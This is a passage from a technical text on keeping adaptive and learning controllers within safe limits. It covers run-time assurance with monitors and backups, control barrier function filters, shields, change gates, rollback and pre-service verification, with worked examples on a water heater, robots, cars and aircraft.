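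The researchers also gave the robot two backups, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that recovered sooner. They ran 1,000 simulations with each backup alone and 1,000 with both, reversing the adaptive controller's steering for three seconds in every run. The robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path at the handover with both backups, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one. Having both gave the adaptive controller slightly more freedom without reducing safety in these simulations, since no run went beyond 1 metre. On the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

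### ASTM F3269 and ground collision avoidance

The standards body ASTM International has made this kind of design an aviation standard, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM calls the method *run-time assurance* and wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Its first worked example is ground collision avoidance, which US fighter jets already use to pull up automatically before they hit the ground.

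| Component | What it does | In ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal job, without the usual evidence that it is safe | The pilot flies the aircraft |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other components use it | Checks position, aircraft performance and terrain data |
| Safety monitor | Looks for dangerous behaviour and selects the source of commands | Compares predicted escape paths with the terrain |
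| Switch | Passes on commands from one source only | Connects the automatic manoeuvre |
| Recovery function | Returns the aircraft to a safe state or keeps it in one | Rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up |

The **complex function** is usually software, but ASTM also allows a person to fill this role or act as a recovery function. In another of the standard's examples, an autopilot keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot as a second backup.

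The **input manager** can use a known model to check independent measurements against each other. In the heater, it can predict the outflow temperature from the power, flow and inflow temperature. If the thermometer reads much lower than predicted, one of the instruments is faulty.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the 2017 and 2021 editions, defines two boundaries for the **safety monitor**. The outer boundary is the limit itself, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole protective system. The monitor acts at an inner boundary, the trigger threshold, which corresponds to the heater's trip point. Under the 2017 edition, designers place this threshold by adding up the delays in sensing, in deciding and switching, and before the recovery function starts to act, plus the time the function then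 needs to make the aircraft safe. They repeat the calculation for each recovery function.

The switch must never connect two sources at once. If several monitors recommend different actions, the safety monitor must select one before it commands the switch.

The **recovery function** may perform worse than the complex function, but it has to work wherever the complex function operates. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a check in which designers ask, for every operating point (such as each combination of speed and altitude), whether some monitor can detect trouble there and some recovery function can deal with it. If either is missing, they must build it or prohibit operation at that point. The protective components also need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them, so designers cannot rely on unverified components to protect a critical function.

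Ground collision avoidance works by simulating the backup during flight. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe the sequence. The system measures the aircraft's state, predicts the paths it could take to escape, scans the terrain along them and works out how much time remains. It then commands the manoeuvre if waiting any longer would leave too little room. To take invented figures, suppose a jet is descending at 150 metres per second, loses half a second before the manoeuvre starts and then accelerates upwards at 40 metres per second squared. It needs

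$$150 \times 0.5 + \frac{150^2}{2 \times 40} \approx 356 \text{ metres}$$

to stop descending. If the system acted much earlier, it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. The 2017 edition warns that such false alarms undermine users' confidence. The pilot can also override the manoeuvre, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead of Schedule* (2020), a sponsored article.

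Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground under control 34 times, killing 24 people, DefenceTalk reported. In flight tests that ended in 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests were representative of service, a failure rate above about 1 in 560 is unlikely. The Air Force began fitting the system across its F-16 fleet in the following years. In May 2016, a pilot lost consciousness during a training flight, and the system rolled the F-16 upright and recovered it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014.

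These numbers are plausible. The earlier crashes averaged about 2.6 a year, and Defense One counted nine aircraft saved by August 2020, or about 1.5 a year, when only some F-16s had the system. But the published totals don't include how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or how many equipped aircraft crashed anyway.

The record is good evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can protect an aircraft from a controller nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot. It is weaker evidence that they can protect an aircraft from learning software, which might approach the ground far more often than a trained pilot and so give the protection more chances to fail.

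### What the monitor can rely on

A monitor that shares a sensor with the adaptive controller can miss the same danger. Nesti and colleagues' second experiment has this weakness. A neural network steered a small rover along a corridor using distances from a laser scanner, and the monitor used the same scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

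The monitor handled faults in the network well. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within one scan, or 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor. But they showed only one run of each test and never made the scanner fail. If the scanner had missed the box, the network and the monitor would have missed it too. A second kind of sensor, such as a bumper switch, would help.

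A monitor with too little information about its surroundings can also cause trouble, because it has to be designed for the worst case. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, uses a simple laser-based detector to find obstacles that the machine-learning system has missed, and brakes to a full stop if it detects one. The detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car also brakes for obstacles in the next lane.

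In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the monitor use lane positions from the machine-learning system, which designers normally prohibit. They proved that a fault in obstacle detection alone still can't cause a collision if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning neither uses the other's output. The monitor must not use anything that obstacle detection depends on, such as a shared first stage of image processing, because one fault there could affect both the monitor and obstacle detection.

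The guarantee does not cover faults in both functions at once, and in that case the new design does somewhat worse than Perception Simplex. If a fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading along each connection, a failure of both lane detection and obstacle detection has a 75 per cent chance of affecting the driving with no monitor, 50 per cent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 per cent with the new design.

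Bansal and colleagues compared the three designs in 60 simulated drives, ten for each design in each of two situations. They made the machine-learning system miss a stationary obstacle every time:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's own lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Collided in all 10 | Finished all 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 1 of 10 |
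| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the planner the obstacle's location instead of braking at once. The planner found a route around it in 29 of 39 drives.

The improvement is large, but it depends on the lane positions being correct. The researchers assumed that they were, and that every sensor worked. The same driving model produced both the lane positions and the obstacle detections, so a cause such as unfamiliar road markings might disrupt both, even if neither used the other's output. An engineer who wanted to adopt this design should test for such common causes first.

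### Switching too late or too often

Jäger and colleagues' robot shows how badly a monitor can do when its model omits part of the delay. In the idealised simulation, predicting one control step ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path. They then injected faults on the real robot as it drove in circles:

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest distance from the path |
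|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.4 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.1 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.7 metres |

The computed regions were correct for the model, but the model left out wheel slip, motor lag and acceleration limits. For a later test on an urban track, with a neural network steering, Jäger and colleagues chose a setting of 0.6 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres in three runs. But they found the setting by trial and error, so the proof alone does not establish that the real robot is safe. The remedy is to measure the whole delay on the actual machine, from the first sign of trouble until the backup takes effect, and to measure it again when brakes or valves wear.

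A late command can be as dangerous as a wrong one. On the pendulum, a full exchange with the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle, so the monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time.

Rapid switching back and forth, or *chattering*, happens when the system hands control back too soon. If the heater's monitor switched to the backup at 86 °C and back at 85.9 °C, the neural network could immediately heat the water to 86 °C again. Repeating this cycle could wear out the switch and perhaps make the temperature swing. The usual remedy is a gap between the two thresholds. The pendulum's backup took over when the instability index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. The heater's monitor might return control to the neural network only after the water has stayed below 81 °C for a minute.

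If handovers keep happening, the adaptive controller is probably at fault. The 2017 edition of F3269 treats repeated recoveries in a single flight as a possible sign of this. A designer could set the heater to stay on its backup after the third handover in an hour, until an engineer has checked the adaptive controller.

The handover can also cause a jolt, as a sudden change of $K_i$ can. If the heater's idle backup keeps adding up its temperature error while the neural network is in control, the accumulated error changes the heating power abruptly when the backup takes over. The designer should keep resetting the idle backup so that it starts from the power in use.

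Gradually blending the two controllers' commands would avoid a sudden change, but the blend may be unsafe even if both commands are safe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands would send the vehicle straight into the post. Another alternative is a safety filter, which changes a command only as much as needed to stay within the limit.

### When the backup is the wrong action

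A backup that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another. In both of Bansal and colleagues' protected designs, the backup can only slow or stop the car. Their simulated roads had no other traffic, so stopping was always safe there. On a motorway, a car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind, so the monitor could cause an accident by triggering the backup for an obstacle that was no threat.

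The designer therefore has to treat the surroundings as part of the recoverable region. For a car, that means considering the traffic behind it and whether there is a hard shoulder, as well as its speed and position. It also helps to have several backups. A car might pull onto the shoulder if there is one, continue slowly to the next exit if its sensors still work, and stop in its lane only if it can do neither. Each backup needs its own monitor conditions and evidence, and the sensors it relies on must still work after the fault that triggered it.

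When a system has several backup controllers, two dangers may require opposite actions. For example, climbing to avoid a hill could put an aircraft in the path of another. Hook and Skoog's experimental drone has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries, and a component that gives priority to the danger with the worst consequences. It ranks protecting human life above saving the aircraft, for instance. People have to write this ranking in advance, and Nagarajan and colleagues say that how to choose between conflicting monitors needs more research.

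Sometimes no backup is safe. A car in a long tunnel without a shoulder may have nowhere safe to stop if its main controller fails halfway through. The coverage check in F3269 would rule out that tunnel unless the designer added a suitable backup, such as a second controller able to drive the car to the far end. The monitor has to apply this rule before the tunnel entrance, while the car can still take another road.

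## Correcting single actions and screening self-made changes

A backup controller takes over the whole job, even if only one command was slightly too strong. A *safety filter* interferes less. It passes on each command from the adaptive controller unchanged if the system will stay within its limits, and otherwise alters it as little as needed. A *change gate* checks proposed adaptations instead of commands and blocks those that fail.

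### Control barrier functions

A common type of filter uses a margin, $h$, that measures how far the system is from its limit. Suppose the heater's filter has to keep the water below 86 °C, so that the cut-out doesn't trip. Ignoring measurement error for now, the margin is $h = 86 - T$, where $T$ is the water temperature. At each step, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

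With $\gamma = 0.2$, at least 80 per cent of the margin must remain after each step. After $k$ steps, the margin is therefore at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times its starting value. It can shrink towards zero but never become negative, so a heater that starts within the limit stays within it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the same proof.

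Suppose the water is standing still at 84 °C and the controller issues a command every second. At least 1.6 °C of the 2 °C margin must remain after this command, so the water may warm by at most 0.4 °C. Full power warms it by 2 °C per second. The controller requests 50 per cent power, which would warm it by 1 °C. The filter reduces this to 20 per cent, the permitted power closest to the request. A second later, the margin is 1.6 °C and the filter permits only 16 per cent. If the controller keeps requesting 50 per cent, the water reaches about 85.8 °C after ten seconds and then approaches 86 °C without passing it.

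In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{requested}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_{\text{next}}(u) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}.$$

For the heater, this only means taking the smaller of two powers. For a vehicle, $u$ might combine steering and braking, so the computer has to search for the closest permitted combination.

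The designer chooses $\gamma$. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a value of 1 gives a permissive filter, and values near 0 give one that intervenes early. For the heater at 84 °C:

| $\gamma$ | Permitted rise in one second | What happens to a request for 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 °C | Passes unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1 °C | Passes unchanged |
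| 0.2 | 0.4 °C | Cut to 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 °C | Cut to 5% |

Early intervention slows heating. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the filter starts to restrict full power at 76 °C, so the last few degrees of a rise to 80 °C would take longer. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on computer assistance for racing drivers, describes a similar drawback. Gradual corrections are smoother than sudden overrides, but the filter generally confines the car to a smaller set of states than safety requires.

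### Finding a margin that works

The margin $86 - T$ is adequate only if the water stops warming as soon as the filter cuts the power. A function $h$ is a *control barrier function* only if, in every state where $h$ is zero or more, the equipment can carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule.

If the water keeps warming for a while after the power is off, the designer has to subtract the same unavoidable rise that the backup controller's monitor allows for:

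$$h = 86 - T - \frac{r^2}{2a},$$

where $r$ is the rate of warming and $a$ is how quickly that rate falls. With $a = 2$ as before, water at 85.5 °C that is warming at 2 °C per second has a margin of −0.5 °C, so the filter has to intervene before the water gets there. The problem is common in robots. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that their commands often affect acceleration, while the limits concern position.

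A valid function is hard to find for complicated machines. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls this a well-known drawback of the method, and Jäger and colleagues describe finding one as an open problem for nonlinear systems with limits on their commands.

A *predictive safety filter* needs no such formula because it uses a model to look several steps ahead. It checks whether the requested command can be followed by others that keep the system within its limits and bring it to a state where a simple controller can hold it safely. If not, the filter looks for the closest command that can. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used such a filter on a simulated drone, where it looked 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead, 50 times a second. Predictive filters need less preparation than barrier functions but more computing during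 operation. The version in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) reduces this computing by searching for a replacement only when the requested command fails a quicker check.

### Results on vehicles

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter that kept a vehicle away from road boundaries. The driving software had learned by trial and error but had not trained long enough to drive well. In four traffic scenarios, with five 30-second runs each, it caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the filter and none with it. This is strong evidence that the filter can correct very bad driving, but 20 runs are too few to detect rare failures reliably, since a filter that failed in one run in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of getting through all of them.

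A filter can also keep a robot safe but stuck. If the robot's controller steers straight at a goal behind an obstacle, the permitted command closest to "forward" may be "stop", so the robot waits there forever. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn of such unwanted resting points and of endless cycles. They removed these resting points in obstacle-avoidance experiments by tuning the controller and the filter together. An ordinary filter can also cause poor behaviour because it minimises only the present correction. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) notes that it ignores the later corrections this will make necessary.

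### Shields for choices between a few options

Some decisions can't be scaled back slightly. A signal is red or green, and a switch is open or closed. For such decisions, a program can automatically build a *shield* from written rules.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, give the example of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway:

- The two roads must never have green at the same time.
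- Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green must not pass from one road to the other without a moment when both are red.

A table of allowed outputs is enough to enforce the rules on double greens and emergency vehicles. The rule on passing green from one light to the other also requires a memory of what the lights showed before. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield changes at least one of them to red, and otherwise it leaves the controller's output unchanged. The controller may be very complicated, taking account of pedestrians' buttons, the time of day and the weather, but the shield depends only on the rules, so the controller can adapt without anyone having to build a new shield.

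Some rules require planning ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a shield for a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, the rule for closing it is

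$$\mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and each $\mathbf{X}$ means "one second later".

The program treats the problem as a game between the valve's controller and its surroundings, which can set any inflow and outflow within the stated ranges. It finds every state from which the surroundings could force a violation, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to one of those states. The tank's game has 602 states, and the program computes the shield's limits from it automatically. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed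 could drain 3 litres.

A shield can give a learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a bad choice afterwards. Replacement also works with a controller that has finished learning and cannot accept a list. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) extended shields to continuous signals. In a simulated car powertrain, the shield kept the signal within a safe range that changed whenever the powertrain switched modes.

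### What the guarantees depend on

The proofs behind filters and shields assume that the model is right, that the measurements are right and that a permitted action exists.

A filter can tolerate some errors in its model because it measures the temperature again at every step. If full power warms the water by 3 °C per second instead of the predicted 2, a filter with $\gamma = 0.2$ preserves 70 per cent of the margin each second instead of 80, and the water still stays below 86 °C. With $\gamma = 1$, the same error could take the water from 84 to 87 °C in one step.

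A constant measurement error is more dangerous. If the thermometer reads 1 °C low, the filter lets the water approach 87 °C. The designer can subtract the largest measurement error from the margin and tighten the rule by the model's largest possible one-step error. If these errors are 1 °C and 0.1 °C, the usable margin at a reading of 84 °C is 1 °C, and the permitted rise is $0.2 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.1$ °C. The filter then allows 5 per cent power instead of 20.

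These allowances also make the filter more likely to find no permitted action. Above a reading of 84.5 °C, even zero power fails the tightened rule, because the standing water would have to cool to meet it. Jäger and colleagues add that conflicting limits can leave a filter with no solution, and that the calculation may finish too late. The designer therefore has to specify what happens in these cases. For example, the heater could cut its power and hand over to the backup controller.

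Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the drone's limits so that the filter could always find a command, even one that broke a limit at a penalty. The simulated drone then broke its limits in about 0.2 per cent of training steps, but never in the final simulated tests with the filter on. For the real drone, the largest model error they measured was 0.127, but they set the filter's allowance at only 0.052 because there were many outliers. The filter's guarantee therefore doesn't cover every error they had observed, though this may be a reasonable engineering choice.

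Timing can also weaken the guarantee. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) explains that many filters rely on a proof that assumes continuous correction, but they act only at intervals. In some states, such a filter barely intervenes and lets through a command whose effects it cannot correct at the next step.

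A shield depends just as heavily on its model. If the water tank's inflow rose to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the surroundings match the model.

### Whether a learner comes to rely on its filter

A controller that learns with a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. For example, if the filter always cuts excessive power, the heater's network is not penalized for requesting too much.

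Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this effect on the simulated drone, which had to follow a figure-of-eight within set limits. In their safe training method, the filter corrected the drone's actions, every practice flight started from a safe state, and the drone lost points in proportion to the size of each correction. They then tested each controller with and without the filter. The scores below measure how well the drone followed its path, up to a maximum of 250:

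| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the drone became almost useless without its filter. A penalty weight of 10 removed most of this dependence with little loss of performance, although the unfiltered scores varied widely between training runs. But every controller still broke the limits without the filter, so a high unfiltered score does not show that the filter can be safely removed.

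*CBF-RL* (2025) reports a similar pattern from over 1,000 random test environments. Controllers trained with only a filter did much worse without it, while those also penalised for unsafe behaviour during training could still reach their goal.

Another reply is that reliance does no harm if the filter stays on. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner trained with a filter performs as well as the best possible safe controller if it finds the best behaviour in the filtered environment and keeps using the same filter. The proof requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system outside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. It also assumes that the filter and the way the environment responds do not change.

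Those assumptions are hard for an adaptive system to meet. Scale on the heating element changes how the water responds, and engineers may later have to adjust the filter. The learner then has to adapt to the new combination, and the theorem does not cover its performance while it does. Other work supports the practical advice to make training match use. *FAITH* (2026) found that performance fell when the learner did not train through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies robots that play against an opponent, says it is critical to use the same filter in both stages.

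A filter can fail even when it is left on. Suppose a software fault disables the heater's filter for ten seconds a year. A controller that requests excessive power for one second a day has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so during those ten seconds, while one that requests it constantly is certain to. Designers should therefore penalise the controller for needing corrections during training, count corrections during operation, and keep a cut-out that works without the filter. They should also test the controller in simulation with the filter off, to learn how much it depends on the filter.

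### Change gates

A filter can stop badly chosen gains from overheating the water, but it would have to keep overriding the controller for as long as those gains were in use. It is better to reject such gains before they take effect, which a change gate does between the planning and execution steps of the adaptation loop. The gate can also take much longer over each decision than a filter can.

The gate should run fast checks first. It compares each proposed value with its permitted range, applies any rule that links the values, and limits how much can change at once. If the ceiling on $K_i$ is 0.2, the gate can reject a proposal of 0.5 immediately. It can also reject missing or corrupted values at this stage. Proposals that pass then go through simulated scenarios, as each new neural network does in Diemert and Weber's Type III heater.

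An adapting part that can resubmit rejected candidates may get a bad one through by luck. If each of 20 slightly different versions of a flawed candidate has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The gate should limit the number of attempts and include some scenarios that the adapting part cannot see. The adapting part must also be unable to change the simulator or the pass mark.

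### Run-time verification with ENTRUST

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability of an outcome, or the expected value of a quantity, from a model that includes random events, whereas simulation samples possible outcomes. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) used probabilistic model checking as a change gate in their method, ENTRUST.

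Before the system enters service, engineers model the adapting part and verify, for example, that it cannot get stuck and that it always reaches a predefined safe configuration when it finds no suitable alternative. They also model the working part, leaving blanks for quantities they cannot know yet, such as how often a sensor will fail. During operation, the system fills in the blanks from measurements, checks every configuration against its requirements and switches to the best one that passes. It then adds the results to its safety case. An operator can also review a major change before it takes effect.

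Calinescu and colleagues' main example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. It can switch each sensor on or off and choose among 21 speeds, which gives 147 configurations with at least one sensor on. If it finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change, it must stop.

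In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on. Sensor 3 then slowed from four measurements per second to one. Without a change, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The adapting part checked all 147 configurations and chose sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. It switched sensor 1 on before switching sensor 3 off, and adjusted the speed last. This order kept at least two sensors running throughout.

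The other example is a currency-trading system that uses six services, each available from two suppliers, which gives 64 possible combinations. Each run through its workflow must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9, and the services must take no more than 5 seconds in total. If the system finds no qualifying combination within 2 seconds, it places no orders.

On a laptop, checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. The time grows exponentially as engineers add sensors or suppliers, so Calinescu and colleagues considered this version suitable for up to a few hundred configurations. Checking the heater's ten settings would probably be fast enough.

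In further tests of vehicles with three to six sensors, the adapting part always switched to a suitable configuration if one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. These results show that the gate applied its model correctly, but not that the model would be correct at sea, because the researchers simulated all the faults and assumed that the vehicle's own systems and requirements were sound. The requirement for 20 measurements also concerns an expected value, so some stretches could have fewer. For a limit like 90 °C, engineers would have to require a very low probability of exceeding it, which a few weeks of measurements may be too little to estimate.

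Both systems can also wait safely, because the vehicle can stop and the trading system can hold its orders. An aircraft in flight would need a different safe configuration to fall back on.

### Staged activation and rollback

A new controller that passes every check may still behave differently on real equipment. The heater can first run it in the background, where it receives live measurements but does not control the power. This reveals crashes and late or absurd commands. But the trial cannot show whether the new controller would overshoot the target temperature, because the water responds only to the old one.

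Next, the candidate can control the heater under tighter limits, perhaps with a setpoint of at most 65 °C. An owner who wants to apply the same new setting to 1,000 heaters can test it on ten first. At 50 heating cycles a day each, the ten heaters complete 500 cycles in a day. A trial of that length has less than a 1 per cent chance of missing a flaw that appears in 1 per cent of cycles, but a 95 per cent chance of missing one that appears once in 10,000 cycles, so it cannot replace the other checks.

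*Rollback* restores the last accepted configuration if the new one performs badly. The heater needs a protected copy of the old gains, a trigger such as too much time spent near 90 °C, and a safe way to switch back, including the adjustment to the accumulated error. It must also check that the old gains are still suitable. If the heater replaced option 9 because the inflow had warmed, going back to it would be dangerous, so the heater should return to option 1 instead. After a rollback, the gate should block the failed candidate until an engineer has reviewed it, or the adapting part may propose it again within minutes.

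Finally, the gate has to block changes that would invalidate the safety filter. Suppose the adapting part saves computing time by running the controller and filter every ten seconds instead of every second, while the filter's model still assumes one-second steps. At 84 °C, the filter would again permit 20 per cent power, but the water would warm by 4 °C, to 88 °C, before the next correction. Any change to a quantity in the filter's model therefore needs a matching change to the filter, and engineers have to verify the two together.

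## Verifying the limits before the system goes into service

A limit protects people only if it is correct and the equipment that enforces it works. Engineers can check both in seven steps before an adaptive system enters service. The early steps need only documents and models, so mistakes found there are the cheapest to fix.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Review of limits against hazards | Every listed hazard has a limit | Hazards that nobody listed |
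| Proof of the monitor and backup logic | The logic keeps the limit in every case the model covers | That the model matches the equipment |
| Reachability analysis | No permitted sequence of events breaks the limit | The same, and it becomes slow for complicated systems |
| Search for failing scenarios | Specific failures | That no others exist |
| Fault injection | The protection copes with the faults tried | Faults and combinations not tried |
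| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | The real electronics act correctly and in time | How the real process behaves |
| Shadow running | What the new equipment would do with live data | What would happen if it had control |

### Reviewing the limits and proving the logic

The review is ideally done by an engineer who did not write the limits. For each hazard and unsafe action in the hazard analysis, the engineer finds the limit that prevents it, the instrument that measures the limited quantity and the component that enforces the limit. For the heater, this might reveal that no component enforces the rule about adopting all three gains together. The engineer then looks for a hazard to match each limit, because a limit without one may be obsolete or may point to a hazard the analysis missed.

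The next step is to prove that the monitor's rule works. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. A car must keep its position $p$ above zero, as if there were a wall at zero. Its controller chooses a new velocity $v$ at least every $\tau$ seconds, and the monitor permits a velocity only if

$$p + \tau v > 0.$$

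The car starts at a positive position. If its position is positive at one decision, the rule keeps it positive until the next, because the car cannot get further than $p + \tau v$ in that time. The position therefore stays positive however long the car drives. KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling physical motion, can confirm this. The proof applies to any controller behind the monitor, including a neural network that hasn't been trained yet.

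A safety proof also depends on the controller choosing again in time. A car 10 metres from a wall may approach at 8 metres per second if $\tau$, the time allowed between choices, is one second. If the computer stalls for two seconds, the car hits the wall. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues made the general point at a 2024 expert seminar that formal proofs of safety depend on context and are not absolute (*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, 2024).

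### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates every state a system could reach from a given set of starting states under any permitted inputs and disturbances. If none of these states breaks a limit, the system is safe, provided the model is correct.

Suppose the heater is holding a setpoint of 80 °C. Each second, its controller removes a fraction $c$ of the gap $e$ between the water temperature and the setpoint. The fraction depends on the gains in use and lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Changes in the inflow add a disturbance $d$ of up to 0.5 °C in either direction. A second later, the gap is

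$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-c)\,e + d.$$

If the water starts between 78 and 82 °C, the gap is at most 2 °C. After one second it is at most $0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 = 2.3$ °C, after two seconds 2.57 °C and after three 2.81 °C. It can never exceed 5 °C, because a gap of 5 °C or less is followed a second later by a gap of at most $0.9 \times 5 + 0.5 = 5$ °C. The water therefore stays between 75 and 85 °C, below the trip point of 86 °C. Each step uses the worst permitted value of $c$, so the result holds even if the adapting part changes the gains every second.

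The same method shows which assumptions matter. If the thermometer can be wrong by up to 1 °C, the range widens to 74–86 °C and the cut-out might trip.

Engineers can also work backwards from the states they want to avoid. Suppose the adapting part may also choose gains for which $c$ is only 0.05. With an accurate thermometer, water at 85.8 °C could reach 86 °C in one second, water at 85.6 °C in two, and water at 82 °C in 14. The starting range now includes states from which the heater could trip, so the engineer should remove those gains from the menu.

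This model has only one changing quantity and leaves out the lag of the heating element. Realistic models have more changing quantities, and the work grows quickly with their number. A grid with 100 values for each of three quantities has a million points, and a grid for six quantities has a trillion.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) applied the backward method to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimated the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing. They measured the network's errors on simulated images, then assumed that the worst error within a chosen bound could occur at any moment. For bounds covering up to 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline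 would stay on the runway for 20 seconds.

At 99.7 per cent, the original steering gains failed but some other sets passed. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds, so an engineer could check a menu of ten sets of gains in about 20 seconds. The result does not cover the largest errors the researchers saw, or errors that real rain or worn paint might cause.

Lin and colleagues also compared reachability analysis with random simulation for a lunar rover driving in the dark. They simulated 10,000 drives from each starting state, with random errors in the rover's estimate of its position, and still missed many of the unsafe states that reachability analysis found. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst case is a series of errors that all push the rover towards an obstacle.

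### Searching for failing scenarios

A scenario search targets failures more directly than random simulation does. The program varies conditions such as when and how far the heater's flow drops, simulates each case and records the smallest margin to the limit. It then tries variations on the worst cases. Over successive rounds, the margin might fall from 4 °C to 1.5 °C and then to −0.5 °C, which breaks the limit and gives engineers a failure to study. If the search finds no failure, that is only weak evidence that the system will stay within the limit, because the search may not have tried the conditions that cause one.

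Engineers may also want to know how likely failure is. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers this problem alongside scenario search. One method is to simulate rare events more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If someone closes the upstream valve in one heating cycle in 1,000, the engineer can close it in half the simulated cycles and count each resulting failure as 1/500 of a failure.

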